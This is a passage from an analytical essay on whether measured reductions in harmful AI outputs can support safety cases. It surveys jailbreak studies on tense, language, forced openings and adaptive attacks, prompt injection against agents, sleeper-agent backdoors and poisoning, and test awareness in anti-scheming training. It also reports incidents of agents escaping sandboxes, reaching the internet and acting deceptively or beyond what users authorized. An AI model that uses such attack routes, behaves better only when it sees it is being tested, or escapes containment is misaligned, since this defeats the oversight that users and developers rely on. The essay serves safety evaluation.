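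More recent models still show an effect of tense. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 requests about risks familiar in Nigeria, such as local kinds of fraud. They wrote each request in English and Hausa and framed it in four ways. Overall, the three models gave safe answers to 40.0% of requests in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future.

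For GPT-5.1 in English, the failure rate rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past. With 60 prompts in each condition, that gap is too large to be due to chance. But the models failed on most of the plain requests too, which suggests that the prompts were more ambiguous than the earlier set or that the automated grader was stricter. Some of the topics were fairly mild, such as cheating in exams. The study is good evidence that tense still mattered in late 2025, but we can't tell from its failure rates whether the problem had grown or shrunk since GPT-4o.

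### A change of language

Developers have made clearer progress on languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of unsafe requests in English. When the researchers tried each request in several low-resource languages, which have little training text, at least one version got a harmful answer for about 79% of requests.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated another early language test on 13 mostly recent models, using ten languages and 81,900 prompt-answer pairs. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that chance could explain.

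Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages, but Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 percentage points less safe and the small Llama 3.1-8B 17.4 points less safe. Lee and colleagues state that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but their figures show a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

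Other tests give different results for how much of the problem remains. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests across nine arrangements of languages within a prompt. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in its four target languages. A wide gap can therefore remain in some languages even after it has closed in the ones developers test.

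The direction of the effect can also depend on the type of prompt. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues found that models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English when the prompts used elaborate attacks. When they shortened the same requests to a sentence or two, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that mismatched generalization to less familiar languages often affected a model's refusals more than its recognition of harm. Even when a model answered a harmful request, the researchers could detect from its internal activity that the request was harmful. The model refused more often when they strengthened an internal signal for harmfulness that they had measured in high-resource languages.

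### Why the opening words matter

Much of the effect of safety training occurs at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 with their base models. They found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the trained and base models was about 1.8 at the first positions in the answer and about 0.5 later.

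A failure rate therefore combines two probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure})\approx P(\text{harmful opening})\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid\text{harmful opening})$$

Training can make harmful openings 82% rarer, and so cut failures by 82%, without changing how the model continues after such an opening. Anything that makes these openings more likely again would then undo the reduction.

The formula for ideal training partly predicts this. Among outputs that share a particular harmful opening, ideal training multiplies the odds that the model will turn back and refuse by exp(gap/β), assuming that a late refusal earns as much reward as an immediate one. With a gap of 6.27β, which cut failures from 5% to 0.01% in the earlier table, the factor is about 530. A model that turns back once in a million times before training will do so only about once in 1,900 times afterward.

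#### Explanations from the training process

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a model has little to learn from supervised fine-tuning or DPO about the later words of a refusal, because even a base model will usually continue refusing once its answer begins with an apology.

In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.98 if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2%, but only 0.02 if a later word already has a probability of 98%.

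The researchers' proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. When they measured two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off nearer 50%. They consider this high for ordinary language, because there are many ways to say the same thing. The theory is therefore an approximation, because the push on a token with a probability of 50% is still substantial, though pushes from differently worded examples may partly cancel out.

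Bach and colleagues instead emphasize that early tokens affect all later predictions, so the parameters that control these early tokens receive training signals from the whole answer. Later tokens receive a weaker signal, and their training remains incomplete.

Bach and colleagues looked for gaps in the training by finding tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the trained model. They then reduced the probability of those tokens during generation. This cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% for attacks that force the opening words of a response. Building the correction into training reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

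These results show that the weakness can be at least partly repaired, but they don't settle which explanation is right, because both predict that training a model from partway through harmful answers will help.

#### How much of a weakness is it?

Changes concentrated in the first few words are not necessarily a fault, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, and once a proper refusal has begun, nothing later needs to change. Most users of a chat service also can't choose how the model's answer starts. The finding matters more for open models, whose users have full control over the output, and for long answers that might turn harmful halfway through.

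*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer continues, although they appear mainly at special tokens that the researchers insert. A developer could use those signs to stop an answer that has already begun.

Newer training methods suppress unsafe tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its method with standard DPO on 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression of the unsafe tokens was about three times as strong as with DPO, and average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, up from 3.3. The model also resisted forced openings better. However, the 200 answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the suppression measurements only show deeper suppression of familiar harms.

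*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that the trained model differed greatly from the base model throughout its answers to safety prompts, but only a little on general prompts. That is a good sign for usefulness, but the size of a change doesn't show whether it is an improvement.

Extending refusal training deeper into a response may also not be enough. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage could turn a model back to harmful text even after a long stretch of refusal. A model trained only to keep refusing may not have learned to recover from such a passage. Training models to recover made them more robust to these passages, and they remained competitive with models trained by other methods against several common attacks.

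### Re-testing defences with adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed set of existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

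Three of the defences changed the model through training. One disrupted the internal states that lead to harmful text, and the other two taught the model to ignore instructions hidden in outside data. Four were filters, meaning separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. The rest relied on extra instructions in the prompt or on hidden checks. None was ordinary human-feedback training (RLHF), so the study is better evidence about how to test a defence than about how well RLHF works.

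No confidence interval could have warned readers of a change from near zero to 90%, because the new attacks were of a different kind.

Ulurmak and Kurban emphasize that attack success depends on the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the grader and the defence. The result therefore doesn't mean that every model will fail 90% of the time against a determined attacker. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found much lower rates. It counted an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful.

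| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion in a single attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

Compared with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 failed 86% less often under persuasion but only 41% less often under adaptive search, so the measured reduction depends on the type of attack. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on both, so improvements don't necessarily carry over to the next version. The rates are per attempt rather than per request, so an attacker who keeps retrying the same request would succeed on a larger share of requests than the table suggests.

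### From chat to action

Most of the results so far concern a model's written answers. An agent can also open files, run programs and send messages, and it may do harm while carrying out an acceptable request. A test of refusals could not have measured the sandbox escapes described earlier, because the harm came from how the model did the task.

Refusals of openly harmful requests may not carry over to agents either. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 harmful web browser tasks. It found that models often attempted harmful instructions as browser agents that they had refused as chatbots. When people reworded the tasks, an agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one using o1-preview attempted 63.

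Those two models are old, and the researchers counted attempts, not completed harm. Still, the comparison shows a gap that chat tests miss. An agent's prompt contains tool descriptions, web pages and earlier actions, while much safety training consists of a request followed by a refusal. Mismatched generalization would predict more failures in that unfamiliar setting, but the experiment doesn't prove that it was the cause.

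Agents also face harmful instructions from sources other than the user. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested three models with instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

| Model | Best fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

Adaptation made a large relative difference for two of the models, but all the rates remained low. This is evidence that newer models resist such instructions better than many published defences did under adaptive attack. But the researchers designed these attacks by hand and think attack methods currently lag behind defences, so a more thorough search might find more failures.

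Even low failure rates can add up over a long task, and one bad action may make the next more likely, so a developer needs to measure failures over whole tasks.

### Failures tied to an untested condition

Some failures may appear only under a particular condition, such as a date or access to a certain tool. A test that never includes the condition can't find them, however many prompts it uses.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models like this. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The hidden behaviour could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

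As with other rare failures, training can't directly penalize this failure if the training prompts never include the condition that triggers it. Adversarial training could teach models to recognize that condition more precisely instead of removing the failure, so that they behaved well on the similar prompts searchers found but still failed when the exact condition was met.

This experiment shows that safety training can leave a conditional failure in place while making the model look safe. The researchers introduced this failure themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such failures arise on their own.

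Anthropic later reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. A failure that arose naturally might leave fainter traces than one researchers had trained in. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a conditional behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main experiments the behaviour was only a switch to gibberish, so harmful behaviour might be harder to plant.

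### When the condition is the test itself

The hardest condition to vary is whether the model is being tested. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a capable model may recognize them. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As a measurable substitute, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

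They taught the models a written set of principles against covert action and trained them to reason about those principles before acting, rather than relying only on human ratings. The results therefore show what a related kind of safety training can do, and training on human ratings alone might work better or worse.

The researchers measured the effect on 26 evaluations, comprising more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a relative reduction of about 97% in each case. This is better evidence of generalization than a test on familiar prompts would be, but rare and serious failures remained.

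The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers also found causal evidence that greater awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, while lower awareness made them more common. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the reduction.

An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model takes covert actions 0.1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and training changes neither rate.

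| | Recognizes the test | Covert actions in tests | Covert actions when it sees no sign of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% of scenarios | 13.0% | 20% |
| After training | 98.5% of scenarios | 0.4% | 20% |

The measured rate could fall by 97% even if the model's behaviour outside the tests it recognizes hadn't improved at all. A case this extreme is unlikely, and the researchers claim only that recognizing tests may have contributed to the drop. But the totals alone don't show how much of the drop comes from recognition and how much from better behaviour.

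Developers can compare the model's behaviour in scenarios where it mentions a test with its behaviour in scenarios where it doesn't. This comparison is imperfect because a model may recognize a test without writing so, and because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways. Directly changing the model's awareness of being tested, as the researchers tried to do, gives stronger evidence, provided that the intervention doesn't also change its behaviour for some unrelated reason.

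More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replay of real conversations and its simulated coding sessions (both described in the last section), reduce the problem. A more capable model might still notice differences from real use that OpenAI's model judge missed, so developers need to repeat that check as their models improve.

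## How much weight should this evidence carry in a safety case?

A safety case has a claim, such as "this chatbot is acceptably safe for the public to use", evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A careful developer also records the doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters, and explains how it dealt with each one.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could also help companies and governments decide whether the most capable AI systems are safe enough.

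*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between arguments that a model lacks the ability to cause a harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to cause it. A reduction in disallowed outputs can support only the argument that the model can be trusted, because training has made those outputs less likely but the model can still produce them.

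### A short case based on an 82% reduction

Here is an invented safety case of the kind that a percentage reduction invites:

- **Claim:** The new chat model is acceptably safe for release to the public.
- **Evidence:** On 10,000 difficult prompts, it failed 0.9% of the time. The old model failed 5% of the time.
- **Argument:** Safety training has made failures 82% rarer, so few users will receive harmful answers.

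Getting from the evidence to the claim takes at least six steps, and the test supports only the first, in part.

| Step | Support from the 82% figure | Doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures on the test fell by about 82% | Partial | The grader may miss failures or flag acceptable answers |
| Severe failures fell too | None | They are too few to affect the total |
| Failures on users' prompts fell by a similar proportion | None | Users write other kinds of prompts, and some keep retrying |
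| The model behaves the same way outside tests | None | It may recognize a test |
| Users can tolerate the failures that remain | None | Nobody has said how many are tolerable |
| The released system will stay like the tested one | None | Updates, new tools or a disabled filter could change it |

A developer can fill several of these gaps with more evidence. Reporting results by category would help show how often severe failures occur, and replaying conversations would help show how the model responds to users' prompts. But no test can determine how many failures are tolerable, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

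### Starting from the tolerable failure rate

It is better to settle that question before running the test. For a given kind of harm,

$$\text{tolerable failure rate}=\frac{\text{tolerable harms per year}}{\text{uses per year}\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{failure})}$$

The last term is the chance that a failure leads to the harm. Many failures do not, because a user may ignore bad advice or be unable to follow it.

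The table applies the formula to a hypothetical service that answers 100 million requests a year. The last column gives the number of prompts the model would have to pass, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

| Failure | Tolerable harms per year | Chance that a failure causes harm | Tolerable failure rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly offensive answer | 2,000,000 | 100% | 2% | 150 |
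| Dangerous advice to one person | 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| Useful help with a weapon of mass destruction | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

(A tolerable number of 0.0001 harms per year means one expected in 10,000 years.)

For mildly offensive answers, the test in the short safety case provides most of what a reviewer needs. It found 90 failures in 10,000 prompts, so the upper confidence bound is about 1.1%, well below 2%. This calculation uses the remaining 0.9% failure rate, not the 82% reduction. A reviewer would still need to know whether the prompts were representative and the grader accurate, and a developer can investigate both with reasonable effort.

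For the weapon, a test of 10,000 prompts is 300,000 times too small to establish a rate near one in a billion, even if the model passes all of them. A larger reduction in harmful outputs wouldn't help much, because the test would still provide almost no information about rates that low.

Developers have tended to state such requirements in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A reviewer still has to turn "sufficiently" into a number to judge whether a test is large enough to show that the safeguards meet this requirement.

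### The case for counting reductions, and the case against

Reducing harmful outputs can prevent a lot of harm even when the reduction falls far short of proving a model safe. If every failure of some kind does the same damage, 82% fewer failures do 82% less damage, whatever the starting rate. When the alternative to releasing a new model is leaving the old one in service, the new model can therefore be the safer choice without meeting any absolute standard, provided it doesn't introduce new dangers.

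Developers can also find and correct failures after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks began to fail in unfamiliar ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, then restored limited access. For faults that do limited damage, this cycle may make a system safer than longer testing before release would.

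Monitoring can be fast, too. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026 through a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence than the live alert, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack and already knew what had happened.

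These arguments depend on having time to recover from a failure. An alert after 15 minutes can allow someone to stop an attack that takes 30 hours, but it comes too late if a user has already copied weapon instructions. The arguments also depend on someone noticing the failure. A subtle flaw in a program may go undetected for years, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests before deployment had missed the long-task model's new failures.

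The argument from expected harm also changes when failures differ in severity. In the earlier example, training cut common failures from 495 to 85 per 10,000 outputs but left severe failures at 5.

| Harm from one severe failure, relative to a common one | Total harm before | Total harm after | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 90 | 82% |
| 10 times | 545 | 135 | 75% |
| 1,000 times | 5,495 | 5,085 | 7% |

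An 82% reduction in failures can therefore mean an 82% reduction in harm or only a 7% reduction. An 82% reduction in harm is a good reason to prefer the new model. A 7% reduction is still an improvement, but a reviewer who gave it the same weight would greatly overestimate how much safer the new model is.

Both sides can accept that the weight of this evidence should depend on the type of harm. For frequent, recoverable harms, the measured reduction in harmful outputs and the rate that remains can support much of the safety case. If a single failure would be catastrophic, these measurements can't support that much of it, and the developer needs another kind of evidence. Kaur's calculations lead to a similar distinction, and Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks for the rarest harms.

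### What a clean record predicts

Software engineers faced this problem well before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, for which the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation. They argued that testing alone can't establish reliability at that level, even if the software never fails a test.

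Their argument concerns what a clean record implies about future use. Suppose that before testing, an assessor treats every failure rate $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, Bayes' rule makes low rates more probable, and the distribution of $p$ becomes

$$f(p)=(n+1)(1-p)^n$$

At a given $p$, the chance that the next $N$ uses are also clean is $(1-p)^N$. Averaging this over the distribution gives

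$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

For a model that has passed 10,000 tests, the formula gives the following:

| Future uses | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, a model that produces no harmful outputs in testing has about an even chance of producing none in the same number of later uses. To be 99% sure of a million uses without a harmful output, an assessor would need about 99 million tests without one.

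#### When a more optimistic prior is justified

A developer could fairly object that the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the first output will be a failure, which nobody believes of a modern chatbot. A prior that favours low failure rates will give a better forecast. For example, a prior proportional to $(1-p)^m$ has the same effect as adding $m$ clean tests to the record.

After 10,000 clean tests, an assessor who wants to be 90% sure that a million uses will be clean needs $m$ to be about 9 million. The prior would then carry 900 times as much weight as the tests, so most of the work in the safety case should go into justifying the prior.

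An 82% fall in common failures bears on rare ones only if the training generalized to them. Other evidence could support a safety case much more strongly. An earlier model's record over many millions of similar uses is relevant if the new model closely resembles it. Evidence that the model lacks the knowledge needed to cause a harm would also help, particularly if researchers had tried to train it to cause that harm and failed. A hard limit in the surrounding software, such as having no internet connection, could rule out some failures altogether.

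Conservative Bayesian methods, which researchers developed for safety-critical software, let an assessor claim only part of a prior. The assessor might be 90% confident that a model can't fail in a certain way, but have no idea how often it would fail if that turned out to be wrong. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If θ is the confidence that the failure rate is zero, the chance of $N$ clean uses after $n$ clean tests is at least

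$$\min_p\;\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n+N}}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With θ at 90%, the guaranteed chance of a million clean uses is:

| Clean tests | Chance of a million clean uses, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 97.4% |

Ten thousand clean tests add half a percentage point. The worst case after those tests is a failure rate of about five in a million. A model with that rate would pass all 10,000 tests about 95% of the time, then almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses. The result may look pessimistic because the calculation uses only what the assessor claimed to know.

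A failure rate of exactly zero is also a strong assumption for a language model, since ideal training with a KL penalty never reduces the probability of a possible output to zero. In practice, θ would be the confidence that the rate is too low to matter over a million uses, but this change makes little difference to the table. All these calculations assume that future uses resemble the tests.

### Confidence and residual doubt

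Even a strong claim can rest on a weak argument. A developer might claim that a model fails at most once in a million uses and be 95% confident in the argument for it. If the argument is wrong and the true rate is 0.1%, the average over both possibilities is

$$0.95\times0.000001+0.05\times0.001\approx0.00005$$

The average failure rate is about 50 in a million, fifty times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. Reducing that chance would lower the average more than tightening the claimed limit to one in a billion, which would hardly change it.

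Barrett and colleagues examined how to assess this kind of confidence with Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby helped develop for safety-critical systems. The assessor first checks whether the claim would follow if all its supporting statements were true, then whether the evidence for each statement is strong enough. People assigned to find flaws look for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters. The developer answers a defeater by adding evidence or by changing the system or the argument. Any remaining doubt has to appear in the case as a residual risk, with reasons for accepting it.

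The researchers then quantified their confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. They did this in two ways, by multiplying the components' probabilities and by adding up the doubts about each. With either method, 95% confidence that all seven held required about 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying would give 70% and adding the doubts would give 65%.

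By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who was 95% confident in each of the six steps listed earlier would have only 74% confidence in the claim about the 82% reduction. Barrett and colleagues expect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. They also caution that their result assumes the components are independent and all necessary. A developer with several different arguments for the same claim might do better, since one could still hold if another failed.

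Their probabilities came from a panel of language models acting as experts. This procedure is easy to repeat, but its estimates may not be accurate, and models trained on much the same text may overlook the same problems. The researchers found it hard to produce credible numbers and thought much of the value lay in looking for doubts. They also note that AI developers have no standard for how much assurance is enough, whereas standards exist for car electronics and aircraft software.

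#### Should a safety case rest on tests of the finished model?

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI share a name with an established practice but leave out much of its content. In other industries, engineers start the case when a project begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards early and choose designs that reduce them. In the AI literature, the case is mostly about whether to deploy a model, and the model counts as safe because the developer couldn't find serious problems in it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not simply because test planes haven't crashed.

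They also criticize a widely used template because it gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Barrett and colleagues based their analysis on a template with the same claim. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written mainly to confirm a decision the company has already made.

The criticism applies to the short safety case above, which describes the finished model's behaviour but doesn't explain why that behaviour should be reliable. A developer could fairly reply that aircraft engineers can predict much of a design's behaviour from physics, while nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network, so its safety case has to rely more on tests. That explains why developers rely on tests, but it doesn't make the tests more informative. The case would be stronger if it included records of how the developer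 chose the training data, what it changed after earlier failures, and why it expected those changes to generalize.

### When two safeguards miss the same outputs

Most companies do not rely on a model's training alone. They may add a filter that blocks harmful answers before users see them. Suppose that a model fails on 0.1% of requests and a filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If the two are independent, harmful answers reach users at a rate of

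$$0.001\times0.01=0.00001$$

or 0.001%. But if the filter misses half of the outputs on which this model fails, the rate is 0.05%, fifty times higher. The filter may still catch 99% of the answers in a standard test set. Its performance on the model's own failures is what matters.

There are good reasons to expect the model and the filter to fail on the same inputs. They may have learned from similar data, so both may be weak in the same languages or unusual formats. A developer may also have used the same grader to train the model and to label data for the filter.

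Safety training can create the dependence. In another invented example, a million requests to an untrained model produce 5,000 ordinary failures and 500 unusual ones. Training removes 90% of the ordinary failures and none of the unusual ones. The filter catches 99% of the ordinary failures and misses all the unusual ones.

| Per million requests | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
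| Ordinary failures | 5,000 | 500 | 90% |
| Unusual failures | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| All model failures | 5,500 | 1,000 | 82% |
| Failures that reach users | 550 | 505 | 8% |
| Share of failures that the filter misses | 10% | 50.5% | – |

The developer can accurately report that training cut the model's failures by 82% and that the filter catches 99% of ordinary harmful answers. But users receive only 8% fewer harmful answers, because training mostly removed failures that the filter would have caught anyway.

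#### Evidence for independence

The most direct test is to run the filter on harmful answers that the trained model produced and count the misses. By the rule of three, showing that the filter misses at most 1% takes about 300 such answers with no misses. If 0.1% of the model's outputs are harmful, finding 300 by ordinary sampling takes about 300,000 outputs. Methods that amplify rare failures could reduce the number of outputs needed, but the filter may recognize amplified failures more easily than natural ones. The developer should also report misses by category, since a low average miss rate could hide a kind of failure that the filter never catches.

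Testers should attack the whole system as well as its parts. An attacker will look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter, so success rates measured separately are weak evidence of how often attacks will beat the two together. Building the filter from a different model, with different data and graders, makes shared weaknesses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A safeguard can also be missing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If a filter misses 1% of harmful answers when running but is off for 2% of requests, it misses about 3% overall, or more if the unprotected requests are unusually risky. A safety case that relies on a filter therefore needs records showing that the filter was running.

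### What developers now commit to

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

Many of the guidelines concern who can challenge or stop a run. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer has a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause runs if a new discovery undermines the case. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence.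 These rules are close to the Assurance 2.0 requirements for handling defeaters.

These safety cases use behavioural failure rates mainly as part of alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists such tests alongside worst-case stress tests, containment, monitoring and a review of residual risks. He calls the full version "a good aspirational list" but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the developer should also set thresholds that would block a run and track whether models recognize tests. The newspaper notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they don't determine how much an 82% reduction should count when a company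 decides whether to release a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before each new stage of use. During training, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As more people gain access to a model, alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. The rate of harmful behaviour therefore becomes more important as the number of uses grows and the rate that OpenAI can tolerate falls.

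Bad results can carry more weight than good ones, because a common failure is reason enough to stop a release even if the test doesn't measure the rarest failures. According to thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized.

Outside assessors have also begun to examine parts of the argument. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements with four organizations whose work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo Research will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Test results bear directly on only some of these questions. InfoCom's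 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more recent proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. For the first level, the proposal focuses on whether people can monitor the model. It leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims. Four of these are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report expresses probabilities in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

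Anthropic bases the claim about severe and pervasive unknown misalignment on its experience with earlier models and with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, on how it trained the current models, and on an assessment of those models' alignment. Tests of the finished models are thus one part of the argument, and the inclusion of training history partly answers Feakins and colleagues' criticism.

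Each support alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are claimed to make it "very unlikely". Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the supports are. If each one independently cut the odds to a third, the four together would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. If they all relied on the assumption that a misaligned model would reveal itself to its testers, four might be hardly better than one. Kaur argues in terms of information that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, adding more kinds of test can't reveal more than that strategy allows.

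Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. In its investor prospectus, it also calls this "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’* in The Business Times.

Events outside planned tests have changed Anthropic's assessment. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organization's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods in Anthropic's report but agreed that the risk was low, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

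The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet verify conclusions of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She worries that people are talking about auditing safety cases before the science can support it. Her objection applies most strongly to catastrophic risks. An auditor can estimate how often a model gives mildly offensive answers by counting them in a sample of conversations.

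### What a reported reduction should include

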